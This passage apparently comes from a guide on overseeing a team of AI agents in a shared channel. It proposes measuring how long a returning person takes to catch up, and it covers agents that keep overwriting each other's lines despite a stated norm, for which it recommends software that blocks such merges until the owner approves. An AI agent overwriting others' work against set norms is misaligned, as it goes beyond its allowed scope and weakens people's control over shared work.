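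Hildebrandt also suggests measuring how long someone who has been away needs to catch up. For example, Leila might return from a day off and check the channel to learn whether the login fix is live, who decided that, and what is still uncertain. If this takes her half an hour, the agents are posting too much or recording too little, even if every other measure looks good.

When a count stays high, Ruth and Imran should first check whether the norm was in the agents' context. If it wasn't, they need to fix how it loads. If it was and the agents still overwrite each other's lines, software should block those merges until the owner approves them. This will help more than adding another sentence to norm 8.
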